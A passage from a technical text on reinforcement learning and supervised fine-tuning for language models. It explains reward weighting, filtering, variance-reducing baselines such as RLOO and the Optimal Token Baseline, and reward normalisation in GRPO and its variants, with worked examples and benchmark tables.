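Conditional training puts the reward score in the prompt during training, then puts a high score in the prompt when the model is used. Human graders also ranked conditional training and PPO highest and reward-weighted regression lowest, but they preferred filtering to supervised fine-tuning.

These scores are weak evidence against reward weighting in general. Hu and colleagues set β to 5 and normalized the rewards, most of which then lay between −2.5 and 2.5. Most weights therefore lay between 0.61 and 1.65, so the method was close to plain imitation of a dataset that included responses from the reward model's comparison data. The team also did only one round, using responses from existing datasets rather than from the policy.

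In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried such weights during pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with a score for each sentence or line of code. The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, personal information and violations of a Python style guide. Every alternative to standard pretraining that they tested reduced unwanted content, including reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression. But only conditional training was among the best compromises between unwanted content and general ability on all three tasks. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by later standards and learned from internet text and code rather than from their own responses.

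### Filtering

The simplest weights are 0 and 1, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A model generates many responses, a checker or reward model selects the good ones, and ordinary supervised training fits the model to those. The method is popular largely because it needs no new loss. Davis and Recht show that, with fresh samples and binary rewards, it approximately maximizes the logarithm of the success probability rather than the probability itself.

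Several well-known methods are versions of this procedure. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman et al., 2022) has the model write out its reasoning, then trains it on the solutions that end in the right answer. If the model fails a question, STaR gives it the answer as a hint and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that answer. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training; Gulcehre et al., 2023) generates a large batch of responses and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time. RAFT (Reward-Ranked Fine-Tuning; Dong et al., 2023) samples several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

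The filter determines the target. If the threshold lies between 0 and 1 in the three-response example, A and C both pass, and the fit keeps their original ratio of five to two even though C has twice the reward. A threshold between 1 and 2 leaves only C. Keeping the best of a few samples gives a target between these two. With four samples per prompt, C appears in 59% of the groups, so a fit to the winners gives about (0.40, 0.01, 0.59). Generating more responses per prompt therefore makes the selection stricter but takes more compute.

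If the pass mark were fixed and the fit were complete, a second round would change nothing, because every response from the new policy would already pass. Repeated rounds help in practice because real fits are incomplete and progress on some prompts carries over to others. A model that fails every attempt at a hard problem in the first round may solve it once in the second, and that solution enters the training data.

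### Supervised fine-tuning as a lower bound

Filtering also gives a way to connect ordinary supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The argument starts by writing the average reward under π as an average over samples from μ:

J(π) = E_μ[(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) · r(x, y)]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. If rewards are never negative, we can put the ratio π/μ in place of u and multiply by r without reversing the inequality:

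J(π) ≥ E_μ[r · (1 + log(π/μ))] = E_μ[r · log π(y|x)] + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the policy being trained. If r is 1 for successes and 0 for failures, the remaining term is the average log-likelihood of the successful responses, multiplied by how often μ succeeds. Supervised fine-tuning on the successes therefore raises a lower bound on expected reward. The inequality is an old result that Qin and Springenberg (2025) apply to language models in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.

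At the start of training π equals μ, every ratio is 1, and the bound equals the true average reward in both value and gradient. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from μ. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes 1 + log 10 = 3.3 to the bound instead of 10, and one that has become a tenth as probable contributes −1.3 instead of 0.1. In the three-response example, the full fit with raw rewards has a true average reward of 1.44 and a bound of 1.27. The best policy always produces C and has a true average reward of 2, but its bound is minus infinity because A has a positive reward and zero probability, so maximizing the bound cannot lead to this policy.

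Qin and Springenberg show the same limitation with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. The data-collecting policy pulls each lever equally often, so the right lever produces twice as many successful pulls as the left. A model fitted to the successful pulls chooses the right lever two thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. This is better than the data-collecting policy's average of 3/4, but worse than the 1 it would get by always choosing the right lever.

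### Tightening the bound

To correct this, Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT) multiplies each successful response's log-likelihood by q(y|x)/μ(y|x), where q is a slightly delayed copy of the policy. In the lever example, once the policy chooses right two thirds of the time, the weights are 2/3 for left and 4/3 for right. Fitting with those weights gives right a probability of 0.8, the same as filtering fresh samples from the new policy would. The ratio therefore replaces another round of sampling, and repeating the process leads the policy to choose right every time. For long responses, the ratio is a product over many tokens and can become extreme, so the method clips it, which keeps training stable but loosens the bound again.

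In the main test, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on the easier MATH500 they were nearly equal. The derivation does not fully explain the gains. Google's Gemini model wrote the traces, so μ was Gemini, but Qin and Springenberg could not compute Gemini's probabilities and used the starting Qwen model instead. The resulting ratio measures how much more probable a trace has become during training, so traces that the model has already learned well get larger weights.

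*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later compared its method, PSFT, with iw-SFT. The two behaved similarly during training, but PSFT's final results were better.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT*, uses a simpler weight. It multiplies each token's log-probability by the token's current probability, which is held constant during differentiation. Since π · ∇ log π = ∇π, the update follows the gradient of each training token's probability instead of its log-probability. Tokens with low probability under the model therefore have little influence. This can help when the model already has most of the relevant skill and the training text differs in style from the model's own output, but it is a poor way to teach new facts.

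Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found this difference in practice. They argue that DFT maximizes a tighter bound than ordinary supervised training but can drift, because the examples that the model already finds probable get more weight and so become more probable still. Their method, ASFT, adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the original model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and Llama-2-7B on medical questions, with these average scores:

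| Method | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 30,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 30.5 |

The medical result depends on combining DFT with the KL penalty. DFT alone made the model worse, and ordinary supervised training with a KL penalty scored only 31.0. On mathematics, DFT alone produced most of the gain, and at 30,000 examples it scored slightly higher than ASFT. On the medical questions, ASFT scored 42.0 after 0.65 hours of training, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 42.3 after 21.6 hours. ASFT needed more than twice the memory of ordinary fine-tuning because it keeps a second copy of the model.

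Small differences in these results deserve caution because Zhu and colleagues give DFT's medical average as 29.2 in one table and 26.0 in another for the same model and number of examples. They also use final accuracy as a stand-in for how tight the bound is, so the experiments do not test the theory directly. Accuracy could improve for other reasons, such as the penalty preserving what the model already knew.

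*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) multiplies each update by one minus the model's current success probability, so examples the model has mastered count less, whereas DFT gives more weight to tokens that are already probable. The method is motivated by the claim that supervised training gives the same coefficient to mastered examples and examples the model cannot solve. This partly overstates the problem, because the log-likelihood gradient of a mastered response is already small. In the three-logit model, a gradient step on a response with probability 0.99 raises its logit by only 0.01 per unit of step size.

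### Stability and ignored failures

Fitting only to successes is stable because log-likelihoods cannot exceed zero, so a sum of them with positive weights has an upper bound. Training moves the policy toward the fixed target μ · w / Z. If a response in a fixed batch has a negative weight, the objective can grow without limit as that response's probability falls toward zero, so methods that reuse failures need further safeguards. Le Roux and colleagues add that supervised training matches its target quickly, even for good responses that the policy rarely produces. This makes filtering a sensible choice when generating responses takes a lot of compute and each batch will be reused many times.

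The drawbacks of filtering are greatest on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, filtering discards 99 responses for each one it keeps, although generating them took most of the computing time. The policy also stays close to μ, which limits how much it can improve without new samples. As in the lever example, we can't tell from the successes alone how often each choice failed. Recovering that information requires either the probabilities under μ, as in iw-SFT, or new samples from the improved policy.

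A gradient method with rewards of 1 and 0 also takes no step on failures, yet its expected update is the exact gradient. Failures still affect training because an unreliable approach produces fewer successes, so it is reinforced less often, and each new batch reflects the current success rates. Ignoring failures therefore limits the final policy mainly when training continues on an old batch. With fresh samples, it makes the updates noisier, and a baseline can reduce this noise by giving failures a negative weight. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO, which uses such a baseline, outperformed RAFT.

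## Variance and the choice of baseline

The reward-weighted update is right on average when the samples are fresh, but a single batch can be far off. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, b, from each reward. The difference, r − b, is called the advantage and replaces the reward as the weight on the response's log-likelihood gradient.

### What noise costs

Let g be the gradient estimate from one sampled response. Its variance is its average squared distance from the true gradient:

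V = E[‖g − ∇J‖²] = E[‖g‖²] − ‖∇J‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over all parameters. Averaging N independent samples divides V by N, so the typical error is proportional to 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as many responses.

High variance can also make training collapse. In *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues describe models that improve for hundreds of steps until the size of the gradient surges and their scores drop sharply. They attribute these collapses mainly to variance.

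The three-response example shows how much the weights matter. Responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0 and 2, and the squared lengths of their log-likelihood gradients are 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98. With raw rewards as weights,

E[‖g‖²] = 0.5 × 1² × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0² × 0.78 + 0.2 × 2² × 0.98 = 0.974

The true gradient, (0.05, −0.27, 0.22), has a squared length of 0.124, so the variance is 0.85. The same calculation for two other choices of weight gives:

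| Weight on each sample | Variance of one sample | Samples needed to bring the variance down to 0.124 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.85 | 7 |
| Reward + 10 | 74.5 | 602 |
| Reward − 0.9 | 0.30 | 3 |

The expected gradient is the same in all three rows. With 10 added to the reward, every sample strongly raises the probability of its own response, so each batch reinforces whatever responses it contains. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.9 leaves A with a weight of 0.1. A step of size 1 on a sample of A then lowers C's probability from 0.200 to 0.194, compared with 0.14 with the raw reward. Samples of B, which produced no update under the raw reward, now have a weight of −0.9 and lower B's probability directly.

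### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

The log-likelihood gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, because the probabilities always sum to one. For a fixed prompt and any fixed number b, it follows that

E[(r − b) · ∇ log π] = E[r · ∇ log π] − b · E[∇ log π] = ∇J

The baseline b may even be random. Han and Hu require that, once the prompt is fixed, b be independent of the response whose reward it adjusts. The baseline can depend on the prompt, on past training or on other responses to the same prompt.

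A baseline that breaks this condition can remove the learning signal. In the extreme case, where b is the response's own reward, every advantage is zero and the model never changes.

The proof also fails if the update contains another quantity that depends on the samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the summed gradients of the correct responses by the number of correct responses instead of the number sampled. That divisor depends on every response in the group, so the method instead subtracts the average log-likelihood gradient of all the samples, whose expected value is zero. This generally reduced variance in the paper's experiments, especially with few samples, but no theorem guarantees it.

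### Baselines from other rewards

The baseline that takes the least compute is a moving average of rewards from earlier training steps. It needs no extra model and only one response per prompt, but it gives every prompt the same baseline. Suppose the example's prompt is easy, and its mean reward is 5 points above the moving average. The effective baseline is then 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, and the variance is about 16 instead of 0.30.

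REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates a separate baseline for each prompt. The model generates a group of G responses, and the baseline for response i is the mean reward of the others:

b_i = (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

The update for the prompt is the average of (r_i − b_i) · ∇ log π(y_i|x) over the group. Since the model samples the responses independently, b_i satisfies the condition above. With two responses, the update raises the log-likelihood of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

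The baseline is noisy when the group is small. In the example, the variance of a group's average update, multiplied by the group size G to make it comparable with the single-sample figures, is 0.73 for two responses, 0.45 for four and 0.33 for sixteen. An exact mean would give 0.30. Raw rewards give 0.85, so a group of two reduces the variance only slightly.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the moving average with RLOO in 2024, on summaries of forum posts and on dialogue. GPT-4 judged how often each model's output was better than a reference response:

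| Baseline | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, one response per prompt | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

RLOO had the best result in every column, but it also generated more responses per prompt, so the comparison does not separate the effect of its baseline from the effect of the extra samples.

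Many implementations subtract the mean reward of the whole group, r̄, including the response's own reward. This appears to break the independence condition, but the effect is only a change of scale. The other rewards sum to G · r̄ − r_i, so

r_i − b_i = r_i − (G · r̄ − r_i)/(G − 1) = (G/(G − 1)) · (r_i − r̄)

Each group-mean advantage is therefore (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage. For a group with rewards 1, 0, 2 and 1, leave-one-out gives advantages of 0, −1.33, 1.33 and 0, and the group mean gives 0, −1, 1 and 0. The factor is 1/2 for two responses and 15/16 for sixteen. Han and Hu treat the two methods as equivalent in practice because the factor is the same for every response in a group and can be absorbed into the learning rate. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes more than the overall scale.

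Both baselines give no update when all rewards in a group are equal, even if every response is correct.

### Learned value models

Another network can learn to predict the expected reward, as PPO's value model does. It needs only one response per prompt and can make a new prediction after every token. If the prediction is used only as a baseline, a poor one increases the variance but doesn't bias the gradient. The main drawback is the extra computation. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a value model the size of the policy roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimization.

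The POISE method replaces the value model with a linear regression on the policy's internal activations and a measure of the policy's uncertainty about each token. It generates two responses per prompt and uses the activations from one to predict the baseline for the other. After training on six kinds of task, the open model Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks with POISE and 56.4 with RLOO at the same group size. OLMo-3-7B averaged 49.9 with POISE and 48.3 with RLOO.

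Tests on mathematics show why the baseline must come from the other response. All scores are averages over seven benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 25.8:

| Baseline | Responses per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the same response | 1 | 40.7 |
| Activations from the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO's value model | 1 | 49.3 |
| Activations from the other response | 2 | 50.1 |

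Activations from the response can reflect whether its answer is correct, so a baseline predicted from them cancels part of the reward that the model should learn from. Predicting the baseline from the prompt alone avoids this problem and scored 6.8 points higher with the same number of responses. The gap between POISE and PPO is much smaller, so score alone gives less reason to choose between them.

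### The baseline with the least variance

The mean reward is a natural baseline, but it does not usually minimize the variance. To find the best value, write s for ∇ log π(y|x) and expand the part of the variance that depends on b:

E[(r − b)² · ‖s‖²] = E[r² · ‖s‖²] − 2b · E[r · ‖s‖²] + b² · E[‖s‖²]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[r · ‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

This baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared length of each response's gradient. A response with a long gradient can move the parameters further, so an error in the weight on its gradient adds more noise. Li and colleagues trace the result to work by Dayan in 1991, Greensmith and colleagues in 2004, and Weaver and Tao.

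In the three-response example, b* = 0.582/0.62 = 0.94, and the variance at any other baseline is

V(b) = 0.304 + 0.62 · (b − 0.94)²

Using the mean reward of 0.9 as the baseline adds only 0.001 to the minimum variance, because 0.9 is very close to the optimal baseline. Any baseline above 1.88 would give higher variance than using no baseline.

Using the mean reward as the baseline can also increase variance. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a correct one with probability 0.9 and reward 1, and an incorrect one with reward 0. The squared lengths of their gradients are 0.02 and 1.62, so each failure counts 81 times as much as each success in b*, which is 0.1. With this baseline both responses produce the same update, so the variance is zero. Without a baseline the variance is 0.002. With the mean reward of 0.9 it rises to 0.115, because the failure combines a long gradient with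 a large negative weight. The effect is unlikely to be this extreme in a language model, because real failures are spread over many different texts.

### Why long responses bring the problem back

Researchers long expected variance to make reinforcement learning impractical for text, because each token is a choice among tens of thousands and a response contains many tokens. Several earlier studies found that REINFORCE failed with so many possible actions, but Ahmadian and colleagues point out that those experiments started from random or weakly trained models.

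A pretrained model makes far fewer real choices. In a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Ahmadian and colleagues found that, after the first token, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had over 90%. To see what this does to the noise, take the gradient with respect to the logits at one position. For a sampled token y_t, its squared length is

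w_t = 1 − 2 · π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, this is 1 − Σ_v π(v)². It is almost 1 if all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, at most 0.64 if one token has a probability of 0.6, and about 0.02 if one has 0.99.

Pretraining makes good responses likely enough to be sampled. A model that chose uniformly from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens would produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that high variance is not a practical concern when fine-tuning a pretrained model, but in their dialogue experiments with Llama, the responses from REINFORCE and RLOO averaged only 47 to 61 tokens.

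Noise grows with length. Given the text so far, each token's log-likelihood gradient has a mean of zero, so the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated and their expected squared lengths add up:

E[‖Σ_t s_t‖²] = Σ_t E[‖s_t‖²]

If the noise per token is the same, an 8,000-token reasoning trace has about 150 times the squared gradient length of a 55-token reply. A reward that arrives only at the end multiplies the whole gradient. Tasks in which a model uses tools over several turns have the same problem, and the lengths of the attempts vary more within a group. Choi and colleagues note that large groups also take a lot of compute on such tasks, because each attempt takes many turns.

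### The Optimal Token Baseline

Li and colleagues designed their baseline for these long responses. The classic optimum, b*, gives one baseline for a whole response and requires the length of each response's full gradient, which would take a separate backward pass to compute. Their method uses the formula for w_t instead, which needs only the probabilities that the model has already calculated. At token t, it adds up the values so far for each response in the group, W_t = w_1 + … + w_t, and uses these totals as weights:

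B_t = Σ_i r_i · W_t,i / Σ_i W_t,i

The baseline then changes from token to token even though the reward arrives only at the end. Suppose a group contains one correct response with W_t = 30 and one incorrect response with W_t = 10. The baseline at that token is 0.75, compared with a group mean of 0.5. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.25 and the incorrect one −0.75, so the response with more accumulated noise gets the advantage with the smaller magnitude.

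The experiments trained Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with groups of 16 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. In one setting, Qwen3-8B-Base answered each problem in a single response. In the other, Qwen2.5-7B could run Python code over up to five turns. The table gives each method's highest accuracy (%) during training on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

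| Method | Single response, AIME 2024 | Single response, AIME 2025 | With Python, AIME 2024 | With Python, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 29.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| Response length as the weight | 35.3 | 27.3 | 29.9 | 20.8 |
| One optimal baseline per response | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| SimpleTIR, which filters out invalid attempts | not tested | not tested | 37.9 | 26.7 |
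| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

The differences in stability were larger than some of these gaps. The Optimal Token Baseline remained stable, including in tests with 16,000 tokens or ten turns. With Python, all the other methods collapsed, SimpleTIR last and the rest within about 100 steps. The Optimal Token Baseline performed about as well with groups of four as with groups of 32, and the smaller groups used 66% fewer tokens in the single-response setting and 68% fewer with Python.

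Although noise accumulates as a response grows, length alone is a poor guide to which response in a group adds the most noise. The length-based method assumes that longer responses are noisier, but Li and colleagues found that the longer responses within a group had lower totals of w_t.

The derivation proves less than the method's name implies. The exact optimum depends on how the gradients of different tokens correlate, which takes too much computation to measure. The method instead assumes that these gradients point in similar directions, that the remaining noise is about the same for every response in the group, and that the length of a gradient on the logits is proportional to its length on all parameters. Li and colleagues measured variance with the same formula for w_t that the method uses, so their variance curves are not an independent check.

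The baseline also includes the response's own reward, and its weights depend on the response's tokens. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible and compare it to that of the group mean. But the group mean's bias only rescales the expected gradient, and the same algebra does not apply to a weighted average. The evidence for the method is therefore its stable training in these experiments, which covered only Qwen models and mathematics.

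### More samples per prompt or more prompts

A larger group gives a better baseline, but with a fixed number of responses it leaves room for fewer prompts. Suppose a batch has N responses, with G for each of N/G prompts. Choi and colleagues split the variance of the batch gradient into two parts:

V_batch = V_within/N + G · V_between/N

V_within measures how much the updates from responses to the same prompt differ, and V_between measures how much the average update differs from prompt to prompt. If V_between is a quarter of V_within and the total number of responses in the batch is fixed, moving from one response per prompt to eight multiplies the batch variance by 2.4. For a given baseline, one response per prompt therefore gives the lowest variance.

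Choi and colleagues compared batches with one response per prompt to batches with eight on OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, keeping the total number of responses the same. They calculated each prompt's baseline in advance from eight separate responses, so its quality was the same in both conditions. Eight responses per prompt always gave a higher variance, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains.

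In full training runs, RLOO with two responses per prompt scored about the same as DAPO (a variant of GRPO) with eight. RLOO scored 56.4 and DAPO 56.8 for Qwen3-4B, and they scored 48.3 and 48.0 for OLMo. RLOO's more varied prompts may have made up for its noisier baseline, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

The best group size, meaning the number of responses per prompt, depends on how much compute the prompt takes relative to each response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an upper bound on error that is lowest at one response per prompt when every response takes the same compute. But a model processes the prompt only once and can reuse that work for every response. The paper finds that the best group size then grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio of prompt compute to response compute, so if the ratio becomes eight times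 as large, the best group becomes four times as large. Long documents with short answers therefore favour larger groups.

Longer experiments with GRPO also favour larger groups. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of responses per problem, problems per batch and training steps in experiments totalling about 120,000 GPU-hours. The best number of responses per problem rose with the total compute budget and then levelled off. On problems that the starting model solved in 30 to 60% of attempts, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 responses gave no further gain. On hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, it levelled off earlier.

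On the easier problems, changing the number of responses per problem moved the validation score by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per batch moved it by 1.9%. On the hard problems, the two effects were closer, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

Cheng and colleagues explain the benefit of large groups in terms of interference, in which an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. With the same total number of responses, groups of 128 spread the improvement more evenly than groups of eight and left fewer problems that the model almost never solved.

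These results are compatible with the variance formula because the two studies measured different things. Choi and colleagues measured the noise in one update with an equally good baseline in both conditions. Cheng and colleagues measured scores after long training with GRPO, where a larger group also improves the baseline and makes a mix of successes and failures more likely. They also trained repeatedly on the same 5,000 to 6,000 problems, so the model still saw the other problems when each batch contained fewer. They recommend larger groups when training can pass over the problems many times, and more problems per batch when it can't.

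The group size can vary between prompts. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps the total number of responses fixed but allocates more of them to prompts expected to give a stronger learning signal. The allocation can change from one pass over the data to the next.

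## Reward scale, sign and normalisation

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the noise in an update but not its average. Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the size of each step and the balance between reward and KL penalty. Rescaling the rewards separately for each prompt changes how much each prompt counts, and therefore what the training maximizes.

### Multiplying or shifting every reward

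If every reward doubles, every weight doubles and so does the gradient. In plain gradient ascent, this has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size. A constant factor enlarges both the gradient and the estimate, so it mostly cancels. It still has some effect because Adam adds a small constant to the divisor and many training programs cap the length of the gradient before passing it to the optimizer.

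Adam also can't remove a scale that varies between prompts or over time. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of turning rewards into weights and found that their gradients ranged from 0.04 to 2.8 times the size of a reference method's. At equal learning rates, the model's output tended to lose variety faster when gradients were larger. They therefore adjusted the learning rate for each method, so that differences in scale would not be mistaken for differences in method.

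The reward scale also affects the strength of the KL penalty, since multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by that constant. Adam does not undo this, because it rescales the reward and penalty gradients together. A β copied from another project is therefore a poor guide unless the rewards have a similar scale.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected update when responses are sampled from the current model. Without a baseline, however, the constant determines which responses produce updates. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, only correct answers produce updates, whereas with rewards of 0 and −1, only incorrect answers do.

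### Normalizing a reward model's scores

Ziegler and colleagues normalize each score r to (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the original model's responses. With m = 3 and s = 2, scores of 1, 3 and 7 become −1, 0 and 2. A normalized score of 1 is one standard deviation above the original model's average, so the same β has a roughly comparable meaning for different reward models.

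Fixing both numbers at the start keeps the reward scale constant during training. If s were recalculated, it would shrink as the policy's responses became more alike, which would enlarge the rewards and weaken the KL penalty relative to them, even with β unchanged.

Normalising every score in the dataset with the same offset and scale preserves differences between prompts. If scores vary by 2 points on one prompt and by 0.1 on another, the first prompt still gets advantages about 20 times as large.

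### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO removes those differences by normalizing within each group. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A group with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 1 gets advantages of −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. A group with rewards 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.51 gets nearly the same ones. This helps if a reward model's scale varies arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. It does harm if the gaps of 0.01 are only errors in the reward model, because training then follows the errors as strongly as it would follow real differences in quality.

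When each reward is 1 or 0, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of correct responses in the group. The table gives the advantages in a group of ten.

| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct / incorrect response, mean subtracted only | The same with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / −0.1 | 3 / −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 9 | 0.1 / −0.9 | 0.33 / −3 |

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by 3.3 on the hard and easy prompts and by 2 on the medium one. Yet it is also correct to describe GRPO as concentrating on medium prompts. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) explain why both are true in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Subtracting the mean gives an update of p(1 − p) times the difference between the average log-likelihood gradients of correct and incorrect responses. That factor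 is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for the three groups. GRPO changes it to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Medium prompts still get the largest factor, but by a smaller relative margin.

### What the weights maximize

For right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht worked out which objective each choice of weights implies. Let p now be the policy's true probability of answering a prompt correctly. If a method maximizes some increasing function h(p), the chain rule gives

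∇h(p) = h′(p) · ∇p

Every method considered follows the same direction, ∇p, on a given prompt. The weights determine only the multiplier h′(p), which is the average gap between the weight a correct response would get and the weight an incorrect one would get.

| Method | Function maximized | Multiplier | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log p | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
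| GRPO | about 2 · arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Rejection sampling here means averaging the log-likelihood gradients of the correct responses, so their sum is divided by the number correct rather than the number sampled. The functions for rejection sampling and GRPO are exact only for very large groups. With 16 responses per prompt, the multiplier for rejection sampling can't exceed 16, and GRPO's approaches √15 (about 3.9) as p falls to zero. A large ε in GRPO's divisor brings its objective closer to p.

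The choice of function matters when progress on one prompt competes with progress on another. Under REINFORCE, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 on one prompt increases the objective as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 on another. Under log p, the first change adds 0.69 and the second adds 0.12. Under GRPO's function, both add 0.28, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.20.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. With a single prompt, all of them have the same maximum. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model could answer every one correctly, which would maximise all of the functions. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, neither of which is best for every task. However, their argument concerns the end point, and real training stops well before every prompt has a success probability of one. Until that point,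 the multipliers affect which prompts improve first.

Heckel and colleagues note that when rewards take more than two values, GRPO's division no longer corresponds to maximizing any function of a prompt's average reward.

### Removing GRPO's two divisions

In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Dr. GRPO keeps the group-mean baseline but drops the division by the standard deviation, so it maximizes average success again and matches RLOO up to a constant factor. The division can give one unusual response a very large weight. If only one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it.

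Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length. GRPO originally averaged the loss over each response's tokens, which divided the response's advantage among them. If two incorrect answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The division therefore discourages long incorrect answers less per token and reinforces short correct answers more. Liu and colleagues argued that this bias makes responses longer during training, especially incorrect ones. Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every response, which restores the sum over tokens in the original derivation.

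Heckel and colleagues also give an argument for dividing by the standard deviation. They model a prompt whose success probability p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) · w(p), where w is the multiplier from the table. The time p takes to move from one value to another is then proportional to the integral of 1/(p(1 − p) · w(p)) over that range. If the integral of w over the same range is fixed, the time is shortest when w is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is GRPO's multiplier.

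This result depends on the choice of budget. If the budget instead limits p(1 − p) · w(p), the factor on the difference between correct and incorrect gradients, the same calculation shows that this factor should be equal at every p, which is not the case in GRPO. GRPO's lead in the model was also modest. In Heckel and colleagues' experiments, RLOO and GRPO reached about the same accuracy, so the main reason to remove the division is that the objective is simpler, not that it scores better.

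### Giving hard prompts more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for log p instead. A classifier normally learns by maximizing the log-probability of the correct label. A language model with a checker also has a probability of being correct, but one cannot differentiate through the sampling of its answer. On this view, reinforcement learning maximizes p only as a workaround. The argument continues with an expansion of the logarithm:

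log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is called pass@k. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the k = 1 term, pass@1. The terms with larger k matter most on hard prompts, where p is small.

The resulting method, MaxRL, changes one line of code. It divides the advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation:

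A_i = (r_i − r̄) / r̄

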